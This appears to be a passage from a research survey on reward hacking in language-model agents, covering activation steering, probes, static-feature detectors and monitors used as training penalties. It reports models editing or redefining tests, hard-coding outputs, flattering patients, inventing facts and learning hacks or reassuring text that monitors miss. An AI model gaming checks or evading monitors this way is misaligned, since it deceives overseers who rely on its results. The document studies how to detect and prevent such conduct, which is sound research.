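Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a direction they call *task badness* without any examples of hacking. Three models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B) each wrote short passages about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup, with the work going well in some passages and badly in others. The researchers told the models not to name the state of the task or describe anyone's feelings, so that the direction would not simply capture words for failure or distress. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of passage, after removing components that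 vary a lot in neutral conversations.

To check what the direction measures, the researchers showed the models a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The projection onto the direction rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds. The direction therefore responds to failure and not just to large numbers.

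They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it failed honestly. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before Qwen first edited a test. It barely rose in the honest runs. After the hack, task badness in the cheating runs fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task, while honest runs that kept failing ended at 5.6%.

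Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that the hack relieves the state, and they worry that training could reinforce cheating in response to failure. A simpler explanation for the drop in the state after the hack is that the tests pass once the agent has changed them, so it stops receiving messages about failure.

### Steering against task badness

On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting task badness at 12.5% of the activation's length cut this to 83%, and subtracting it at 25% cut it to 39%. On another task, adding it at 25% raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The effect therefore runs in both directions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also subtracted other directions at the 25% dose on the first task:

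| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests, so its 14-point reduction in cheating suggests how much steering with any emotion direction might achieve. Steering with the task badness direction reduced cheating far more. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split this direction into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder. When both were scaled to the same strength, the emotional part cut cheating to 33% and the remainder cut it to 70%. So much of the effect came from something like distress, although the stories contained no emotional language.

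At the 25% dose, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. In the runs where it eventually cheated, it did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. Qwen's scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two points.

Larger doses stopped the cheating, but apparently by leaving the model unable to register failure, which would also prevent it from reporting failure. At a dose of 50%, Qwen never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after being told that it had failed. It still succeeded in all 20 runs on a solvable version of the task, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

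These doses are about ten times the size of the natural rise before a hack. Task badness can therefore change behaviour when pushed far outside its usual range, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that its natural variation probably explains only part of the hacking. Each of the Qwen results above comes from a single bug-fixing task. The cheating was also fairly mild, because Qwen often justified editing a test by saying that the test had a typo.

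### Results in other models

The results for GPT-OSS show why one random control direction isn't enough. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave the model a programming problem and a function it was not supposed to use, which returns the answer. Subtracting task badness cut the use of this function from 18.7% to 4.0%. Subtracting one random direction left the rate unchanged, but subtracting another cut it to 0.7%, apparently because the model reasoned much longer and solved more problems honestly. By the rule they had fixed in advance, the effect was not specific to task badness. For Qwen, they report only one random direction on the main task.

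Task badness also failed to distinguish GPT-OSS's hacks from its honest failures, because it was high in both. In Gemma on ImpossibleBench, subtracting the task badness direction cut hacking from 42% to 20% at the highest steering strength, while subtracting a random direction had no significant effect. But on CheatBench, where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, steering made no significant difference. The CheatBench instructions did not clearly prohibit copying, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only hacks that a model recognises as forbidden. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested separately.

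Directions with similar descriptions can also be unrelated. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt this direction in their own Qwen model, its cosine similarity with task badness was 0.00, although one would expect the two to point in roughly opposite directions. It also did not separate their stories of success from their stories of failure. They note that the two directions were built by different methods, which may explain the mismatch. A direction's name summarises the examples used to build it, and can suggest more than the direction measures.

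### Desperation without a trace in the text

The comparison directions include desperation because of earlier work at Anthropic. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team used stories to extract directions for emotion concepts. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, who adapted the method, report that the team found the desperation direction causally increases reward hacking and can do so without leaving any emotional trace in the text.

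A CoT monitor that looks for expressions of frustration would miss such a hack. A monitor that reads the actions might still catch it, since a deleted test is visible whether or not the agent expresses frustration. The direction represents the concept of desperation, and the experiments test only its effect on behaviour, so the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

*Breaking Bad* reports partial support for Anthropic's result in other models. Adding desperation to Qwen raised cheating from 41% to 83%, almost as much as adding task badness did. In Gemma, subtracting desperation at a low dose did not reduce hacking on ImpossibleBench, but doubling the dose cut the rate from 42% to 28%.

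### Learning what the grader accepts

Task badness changes from turn to turn within a run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* instead examines what a model learns over many training steps before it begins to hack often. Its main experiment trains Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with incomplete tests that three known tricks can exploit. The paper tracks three of the model's abilities: judging whether a program really solves the task, predicting whether it will pass the flawed tests, and explaining how a wrong program could pass.

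The study measures these abilities with *direct probes*, its term for questions put to the model rather than classifiers that read its activations. The model receives a task, a finished program and a question, such as whether the program could pass a limited set of tests while failing the task. Two LLM judges then score its written answer from 0 to 5. The study's main forecasts of hacking are therefore based on the model's behaviour. As a separate measure, the study reads activations using mean-difference directions that separate high-scoring from low-scoring answers.

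| Ability | Onset in activations | Onset in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | step 22 | step 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | step 43 | step 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | step 96 | step 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, when at least a quarter of attempts were successful hacks. The activations gave only four to seven steps more warning than the questions did, and asking the questions doesn't require access to the model's internals.

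This order seems to differ from the one Wu and Tang found, where hacking attempts began at the first step. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since this study would count a failed attempt to cheat as an ordinary failure.

The forecasts use a combined score, which is the share of a fixed set of known hacks on which the model's answers are rated at least 4 for all three abilities. This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict hacking when the current hack rate was uninformative. Among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that hacked in under 5% of attempts, those with high scores had, 20 steps later, an average hack rate of 37%, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

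However, both the score and the hack rate rise during training. Among checkpoints with the same hack rate, one with a higher score may just come later in training, closer to the point where hacking rises sharply. The comparison does not control for the training step, so the step number alone might predict some of the increase in hacking.

A high score also indicates that a model can recognise an exploit, but the model may not use it. When the experimenters switched to a reward based on the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3% of attempts, while the score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the flawed tests, hacking rose back to 25% within 22 steps. The score was therefore a poor indicator of how often the model was hacking at the time, but a better indicator of how easily it could start again.

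There is also some causal evidence. Removing the activation directions for all three abilities cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, while accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But removing them also led to more ordinary failures and fewer programs that pass the flawed tests and partly solve the task. The study therefore presents this as evidence that the directions affect how the model responds to evaluators, not as a remedy for hacking without side effects.

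### What a warning can say about one run

A forecast for a checkpoint estimates the average hack rate over many attempts. A forecast of 37% may justify monitoring more closely or repairing the tests before training continues, but it does not identify which attempts will be hacks.

Task badness can be measured during a single run, but no particular level of it identifies a hack. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that 73% of the honest Qwen runs at some point reached the level at which the cheating runs hacked. An alarm set at that level would go off in about 35 of the 48 honest runs. Even if it caught all 48 cheating runs, its precision would be only 58%, in a sample where half the runs cheat. These honest runs are an unusually hard test, though, because the agent was failing in all of them. An agent making normal progress should set off fewer alarms.

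The change in task badness within a run is more informative than its level. In 85% of the cheating runs, task badness was higher in the three turns before the hack than it had been 10 to 20 turns earlier, and the size of this rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUC of 0.77. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues knew when each hack happened and measured the rise backwards from it. A live monitor would have to check for a rise at every turn, so an honest run would have many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

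Meek and colleagues saw sharp swings in the signal from their hacking direction shortly before a hack, and suggest that a monitor might work better if it tracked the signal's highest value rather than its average. But Wilhelm and Kao found no consistent rise in their hack score before risky actions. The two studies used different models and directions, so a rule for interpreting the signal would need testing on each model to be monitored.

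An uncertain warning can still be useful if responding to it causes little disruption. Capping is one such response because it leaves most of the run unchanged, and it worked well for Meek and colleagues. Wilhelm and Kao got uneven results when they steered their agents only at moments when a warning score was high, and their largest reductions in cheating came from steering all the time. For an agent that keeps failing, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest changing how it is told about its failures, which would require no steering.

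## Internal and external detectors compared on the same runs

A developer who can read a model's activations can nearly always read its output too, so a probe is worth building only if it detects hacks that the output doesn't reveal, or detects them sooner or with less compute. A high AUC alone doesn't show this, because a simple check of the output might have done just as well on the same runs.

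### A probe and a string match

In a small arithmetic experiment, a simple check did slightly better than the probe at detecting reward hacking. The experimenter used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to work out expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18. A bug planted in the grading program made it accept both the correct answer, −5, and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus, 55.

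At first the model never found the bug, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and it never produced this particular wrong answer. The experimenter therefore printed the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added an example that copied such a number, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms so that honest calculation often failed. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number every time. Its accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

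The experimenter then trained probes to tell copied answers from honest ones, tested them on unseen prompts, and compared them with simpler detectors.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation over the answer | AUC 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the answer | AUC 0.996 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | AUC 0.565 |
| Size of the answer | AUC 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own answer | AUC 0.91 |
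| Match between the answer and the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

The probe learned a real signal, since a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.54. But a one-line string comparison detects the same hack without any training. The probe's high score on the first few tokens isn't an early warning, because a copied answer is only a few tokens long and those tokens already contain it.

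A useful early warning would have to come before the model starts writing, but at that point the probe performed close to chance. The experimenter concludes that the model decides to copy only as it generates the answer. The activations at the end of the prompt may also contain some information about the coming hack in a form that a linear probe can't read. In any case, the model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a hack or an honest answer, which limits how well any detector could predict the result from the prompt.

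The experimenter next tried to produce a better-disguised hack. The checker now rewarded an answer only if it came with at least four lines of working, but it didn't check whether the working was right. The model could have written four plausible lines and finished with the planted number, but it didn't learn to do so. Apart from one brief rise to 6%, the hack rate stayed at zero, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. As with the original bug, training had little to reinforce, because the model almost never wrote fake working that ended in the planted number. Honest working was common and also earned the reward. An example in the prompt could have taught the model to fake its working, but that would have put a clue back into the text.

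Even a disguised hack would have failed the string comparison, and anyone can recompute the correct answer. Probes add little on tasks with an easy, exact check like this. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often disguised hacks arise, because it consists of single training runs of one tiny model. Wang and colleagues' models, trained on maths problems with leaked answers, did learn to write convincing derivations of answers they had copied.

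### Probes that depend on visible evidence

The arithmetic probe may have detected only what was already visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests for this problem with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias, but not with reward hacking. The text can reveal each of these behaviours, for example when a system prompt tells the model to underperform or the model mentions its plan in its reasoning. Researchers normally remove such text when they evaluate a monitor that reads outputs. When the study did the same for probes, their AUC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

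The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probe for bias had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. The probe for sandbagging had an AUC of 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

If this result applies to reward hacking, probes will be weakest on the hacks for which developers most need them. It may apply only partly, because a model that special-cases a test has to write the special case somewhere in its code, while a model that sandbags can leave no evidence except a wrong answer.

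Probes for malicious intent have a similar weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered their AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUC below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than nine out of ten pairs, so its ranking had reversed. The proposed remedy is to train probes on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share the same vocabulary, but so far only a pilot study supports it.

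A prompt's format can also skew a probe's output. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probes responded mainly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

Activations can still contain information that the text doesn't show. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught most lies in transcripts whose wording showed no sign of lying, though the probe was more complex than a linear one. A linear probe trained on examples full of obvious clues can reach a low training loss using only those clues.

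### Inputs unlike the training data

A probe can also fail because the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes to detect cyberattack requests on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also tested the probes on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
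|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

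An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token instead of weighting them all equally, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens removed these misses but caused false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a stray high score. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about equally well but cost 22 times as much.

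Correcting for length did not make the probe robust to other changes. The windowed probe still missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a written instruction but no training on this task. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash.

These probes classify users' requests, not an agent's work, so the error rates don't apply to reward hacking. The difficulty with long inputs probably still applies, because a coding agent may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens and cheat with a single line that weakens a test.

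### The HACKTRACE runs and their labels

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared internal and external detectors on reward hacking itself. Their dataset contains 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns per problem and saw the results of the visible tests after each turn. It could rewrite both its solution and the test file in the *editable-test* version, but only its solution in the *read-only* version.

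Both prompts encouraged cheating by telling the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". The read-only prompt also said that a program could succeed by recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs. Jiang and colleagues added this permission because the model hadn't cheated in any of 160 runs with an earlier prompt that lacked it. The read-only shortcuts are unusual examples of reward hacking because the prompt allowed them, though they still don't solve the problem.

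OpenAI's GPT-5.4 individually judged whether the files from 136,900 of the runs contained a shortcut. Its input was the problem, the original and final tests, a structural comparison of the two, the final solution and the test results. A rule labelled the other 36,661 runs honest because they had failed the visible tests without changing them. A check of 901 such runs found five shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on 133,009 runs from 375 problems and tested them on 40,552 runs from 315 other problems.

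Their main measure compares runs only with other runs on the same problem. For a problem p with $m_p$ shortcuts and $n_p$ honest runs, let $c_p$ be the number of shortcut–honest pairs in which the shortcut gets the higher score, with ties counting half. The within-problem AUC is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{c_p}{m_p\, n_p},$$

where P is the set of 239 test problems that have both kinds of run. Every problem counts equally, whether it has one shortcut or forty. The choice of measure matters. On the editable-test problems, Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a monitor has an AUC of 0.790 if runs from different problems are mixed, but only 0.672 within problems.

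### How the detectors compare

The external detector that comes closest to the probes is a logistic regression on 22 *static features*, which a program can compute from the final files without running a language model. Fifteen of them describe changes to the test file, such as the number of missing test cases. The other seven describe the solution, such as the share of the visible tests' expected outputs that it hard-codes.

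The main internal detector is the probe that averages the eight highest token scores. It joins the activations from layers 18 and 24 for each token i, puts them on a common scale (written LN), and computes

$$u_i = w^\top\, \text{LN}\big([h_{18}[i];\, h_{24}[i]]\big) + b.$$

A combined detector standardises the scores of this probe, two other activation probes and the static features, and adds them with equal weights.

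Jiang and colleagues also tested methods that run the language model again after the agent has finished. The prompted monitor reads the task and the final files and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the submission takes a shortcut. A *self-report probe* adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" after the files, and uses the activations at the end of that answer. The re-reading probe uses the model's activations as it reads the finished files.

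| Detector | AUC, all problems | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Activations during generation | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Activations and static features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |
| Self-report probe on the final files | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 91% |
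| Re-reading probe | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 98% |

Static features and activations were about equally accurate overall (the difference of 0.002 is within the margin of error), but they made different mistakes. Static features did better when the model could edit the tests, and activations did better when it had to put the shortcut in its solution. Together they ranked 0.3% of pairs wrongly, compared with 1.5% for static features alone. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, adding activations raised recall from 75% to 99%.

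So activations add information that these 22 features lack, but that information may already be in the text. The re-reading probe read only the problem and the finished files, yet it did as well as the combined detector, so those files contain enough evidence to identify nearly all the shortcuts. A good enough reader of the code might find the same evidence without access to activations.

The prompted monitor is not a strong test of that possibility. It is an 8-billion-parameter model with no training for the task, and it did very well on hard-coded solutions but poorly on altered tests. Jiang and colleagues report no result for a frontier model as a competing judge. GPT-5.4 would not have been a fair competitor, because its verdicts are the labels. The static features also have a small advantage, because 15 of them come from a structural comparison of the tests that GPT-5.4 saw when judging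 the runs.

### The evidence in the code

The shortcuts in these runs were often easy to spot. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment. A probe could have learned to react to such comments. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found this weakness in probes for other behaviours.

One of Jiang and colleagues' checks is evidence against this. They tested an activation probe on 2,132 passing solutions that models wrote during later reinforcement learning, none of which contained any of a list of telltale words such as "hardcode" and "expected". The probe separated the 233 cheating solutions from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 on all 3,463 solutions, so it doesn't depend on those words. It may still depend on other visible evidence, since a hard-coded answer appears in the code whether or not a comment mentions it.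 Among read-only runs that passed the visible tests, the seven features of the solution alone had an AUC of 0.983. Jiang and colleagues accept that most hard-coded solutions in this setting can be detected from the text.

With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding activations to static features lowered the within-problem AUC from 0.995 to 0.987. The main activation probe had an AUC of 0.920, and checking whether the test file had changed gave 0.942. This experiment used only the editable-test version, and 2,506 of Llama's 2,529 shortcuts in the test set involved tampering with the tests. In *EvilGenie*, the same kind of file check detected hacks poorly because most of them were in the solution file. Whether activations are worth adding therefore depends on which hacks a model tends to use, and a developer may not know this in advance.

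Activations do allow earlier detection than static features, which are available only once the files are complete. With a tenth of the last turn written, the main probe already had an AUC of 0.794, and at the halfway point it had 0.917. When the model could not edit the tests, the AUC at the one-tenth point was only 0.623. However, Jiang and colleagues measured these points from the end of the turn, not from the moment the model began to write the shortcut, so the results don't show that the probe can detect a shortcut before it is in the text. They also compared the probe at these points only with a self-report probe, not with a detector that reads the unfinished code.

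The two approaches differ little in running time. Static features take about 1.2 milliseconds per run, the main activation probe 3.2 and the combined detector 8.4, while the self-report probes take more than 30. For comparison, Qwen3-8B takes about 25 milliseconds to generate a single token. Speed matters most in training, where Jiang and colleagues also used their probes as a penalty. However, Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it works during training.

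### Detectors trained only on successful exploits

The choice of label affected accuracy far more than the choice between activations and text. On the editable-test problems, Jiang and colleagues trained each type of detector again with only successful exploits labelled as hacks, then measured how well it ranked all attempts.

| Detector trained on successful exploits | AUC for successful exploits | AUC for all attempts |
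|---|---|---|
| Static features | 0.833 | 0.246 |
| Word frequencies | 0.789 | 0.331 |
| Activations during generation | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| Self-report probe on the final files | 0.882 | 0.149 |
| Re-reading probe | 0.927 | 0.133 |

All but one of these detectors, including both external and internal ones, usually ranked attempts below honest runs. When the same detectors were trained on all attempts, their AUCs for attempts ranged from 0.946 to 0.998.

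The detectors trained on successes had partly learned to recognise runs that passed the tests, because their labels counted failed shortcuts as honest. A follow-up experiment trained activation probes on successful exploits from the editable-test runs alone. These probes distinguished shortcuts from honest solutions with an AUC of 0.851 among runs that passed the visible tests, but only 0.471, slightly worse than guessing, among runs that failed them.

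A shortage of examples was not the main cause, because when Jiang and colleagues trained probes on equally few attempts from the same problems, the AUC for attempts was 0.941. The problem was also much smaller in the read-only runs, where most shortcuts succeeded and so the two labels mostly agreed.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

The combined detector has an excellent recall of 99% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but about a fifth of the test runs contain a shortcut. If only 1% of runs were hacks, half of its alarms would be false.

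The combined detector still caught 92% of shortcuts at a stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the same hack rate, about nine in ten of its alarms would then be correct. The main activation probe caught 79% and static features only 44%, so combining them is most valuable when false alarms must be very rare. But label errors make a measured false-positive rate as low as 0.1% uncertain.

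Jiang and colleagues also tested their detectors on new runs with more neutral prompts. For the read-only version, they removed the phrase "by any means necessary" and the permission to hard-code. The model then took a shortcut in 37 of 4,000 runs, or 0.9%, compared with about 22% before. The detectors had no further training and kept the thresholds that gave 1% false positives on the main test set.

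The main activation probe caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged about 0.1% of the honest runs. That is roughly 27 correct alarms and four false ones, compared with the one-to-one ratio expected from the combined detector at a hack rate of 1%. Each detector in this test caught between 70% and 87% of the shortcuts and flagged between 0.1% and 0.4% of the honest runs. Jiang and colleagues don't report the combined detector's results on this test, and 37 shortcuts on ten problems are too few for a precise estimate.

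For the editable-test version, they removed only "by any means necessary". The model cheated about as often as before, in 19.5% of runs compared with 16.3%, so being able to edit the tests was apparently enough to lead it to cheat. The main probe caught 82% of these shortcuts but flagged 3% of the honest runs, about thirty times its rate in the read-only version. In both versions, honest runs scored about the same as they had with the original prompts, so the gap in false alarms probably comes from using a single threshold for two kinds of task. If the model cheated in 1% of runs with editable tests, almost four in five alarms would be false. An operator would do better to set a separate threshold for each kind of task, which requires enough labelled honest runs of each.

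Both new sets of runs contain the same kinds of shortcut as the training data, and unfamiliar kinds are harder to detect. When Jiang and colleagues trained probes only on editable-test runs, in which almost all the cheating involved the tests, an attention probe had an AUC of 0.671 on read-only runs, compared with 0.997 after training on both versions. A probe that used only the last token fell to 0.592. The main probe did much better, at 0.959. As in Kramár and colleagues' tests, the method of combining token scores made a large difference when the inputs changed, but here focusing on the highest-scoring tokens was not tested on long inputs, because the probe reads at most 600 tokens.

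### Hacks that leave no trace in the final files

Jiang and colleagues' labels describe only the final files, so an agent that tampered with the tests in its first turn and restored them in its last would count as honest. An agent that found a correct solution somewhere it was not supposed to look and submitted it as its own would too. Wang and colleagues' coding models did something similar when they copied a program from the prompt despite an instruction not to use it.

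In such cases the final program can be correct, so static features and a judge that sees only the finished code have nothing to detect. Activations might reveal that the model copied its solution instead of working it out. But if a probe flagged such a run in the HACKTRACE dataset, the flag would count as a false alarm. The dataset therefore can't show whether activations reveal hacks that aren't visible in the files, and the AUC of 0.997 applies only to shortcuts that a careful reader could find in the code.

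## What happens when a detector is used in training

Most of the comparisons so far tested detectors on runs that no detector had influenced. When a detector is used in training, its score affects what the model learns, so the model's behaviour changes in response to the detector.

### Penalties and filters

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that rewards each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

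$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

A detector can enter this process as a *penalty*, which changes the reward. If R is the proxy reward, ψ the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ the weight of the penalty, the model trains on

$$r = R - \lambda\psi.$$

Some experiments subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the detector's score passes a threshold. A *filter* drops flagged attempts, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

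Whether training penalises flagged responses or filters them out, the model can do well by solving the problem honestly or by hacking in a way that the detector misses. The proxy reward and the detector together are therefore still a proxy that the model can exploit. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. A small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed reward gives it a bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flags the first three words but not the fourth. After training with a penalty, the model consistently used "indeed". Across six toy environments, models trained with penalties or filters still hacked, but almost only in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

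### Why a small penalty leaves hacking worthwhile

Even a detector that catches every hack can fail to discourage hacking if the penalty is too small. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a program received a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the detector's score multiplied by a penalty weight λ of 0.5. The detector gave cheating programs that passed an average score of 0.88, and programs that failed an average of 0.16. Cheating programs that passed therefore received an average reward of 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, while programs that failed received −0.08.

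Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and one cheats while seven fail. With these rewards, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of about 2.65. Without the penalty, the rewards are 1 and 0, the mean is 0.125, and the standard deviation is 0.33, which again gives an advantage of 2.65. The penalty doesn't change the advantage because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and the cheating attempt still has the highest reward. At λ = 2, the same scores give rewards of −0.76 for the cheating attempt and −0.32 for the failures, so the cheating attempt's advantage becomes −2.65. The advantage changes sign when λ passes 1/(0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4.

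Missed hacks raise the penalty needed. In a coding environment built by Wong and colleagues, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. A penalty of 3 reduces a detected hack to 0.5, the same as a program that compiles but fails. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, however, the average reward for hacking is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is still better than failing. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also punish honest programs more heavily whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

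Whether hacking earns more reward than honest work also depends on how often honest work succeeds. If this monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of honest attempts and the model solves 35% of the problems, an honest attempt earns an average of 1.25, compared with 0.8 for a hack. If the model solves only 20%, an honest attempt also earns 0.8. A monitor that is good enough on easier problems can therefore be too weak on harder ones.

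### The December 2025 benchmark

The same researchers published a first benchmark of such monitors in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned the name of the function that runs the tests, and the model could redefine that function in its answer. It hacked in 0.09% of attempts before training but found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. They trained three models with each intervention.

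| Monitor used as a penalty | Accuracy | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% |
| Correct labels | 100% | about 0% |
| Correct labels with a tenth flipped at random | 90% | 15% |
| Linear probe | 80% during training | 0% |

The probe did better than a more accurate monitor, which is surprising. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting something that precedes a hack. But the 15% is an average over three runs, and the model learned to hack in only one of them, so the comparison is between one failure in three runs and none in three. The probe had also been trained on examples of this same loophole.

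An LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) did worse. During training, its accuracy at identifying hacks fell to about 50%. It caught most hacks but also flagged many honest solutions. Penalizing the solutions it flagged still gave some protection, but filtering them out failed to stop hacking in two of three runs. In both cases, the models learned much less about solving the problems than they did with the probe or the correct labels, because the judge's false alarms led to good solutions being penalized or removed.

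Even a filter with no labelling errors left a hacking rate of 0.9%. It removed successful hacks but kept attempts that redefined the test function and also solved the problem. Those attempts earned the full reward, so the model kept redefining the function and did so more often.

### Three environments and ten runs each

The follow-up by Wong and colleagues (November 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. They trained the probe on other datasets that contained no examples of the loophole, and used a larger judge, Qwen3 235B. Most runs still ended in hacking, whether the penalty came from the probe or the judge. The models trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe slightly fewer.

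Simulated monitors with random errors, even those with only 70% accuracy, now did at least as well as the real ones. This reverses the result from December. A model can learn which kinds of hack a real detector misses, but it can't exploit random errors because no feature of its answer predicts them.

The probe's training data probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking well. This approach requires examples of the hack, and a developer who has them may be able to close the loophole directly. Without them, a probe has to generalise from other kinds of hacking. Probes can also stop being useful during this kind of training, because the model's activations can change along with its answers.

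The judge failed partly because the hacks came with reassuring text. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and in 29% under the judge's penalty. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so no single feature explains the failure. The new hacks also fooled three judges that were not used in training. Their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for the training judge. Checking for hacks with a second judge kept out of training may therefore reveal less than a developer would hope.

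Four judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones performed better during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

Heavier penalties reduced hacking, but the heaviest left models giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. That penalty was proportional to the probe's score and worth up to twice the reward for a correct answer. Light penalties had no effect, and the models learned to hack without needing to evade the monitor. Filtering with a probe avoided the change in activations, but models still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise.

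Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the hardest. This agrees with Wu and Tang's experiments, in which hacking returned when honest solutions earned too little reward.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons in two other environments. In a medical chat, the model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer but 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, and it learned to flatter patients. In the other, it wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts as well as their accuracy, so it learned to invent facts. The improved methods flagged more attempts, used easier problems and a more capable judge, and used the probe as a filter instead of a penalty.

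| Environment | Hacking reduced by improved probe | Hacking reduced by improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 22 points | 23 points |
| Biographies | 9 points | 86 points |

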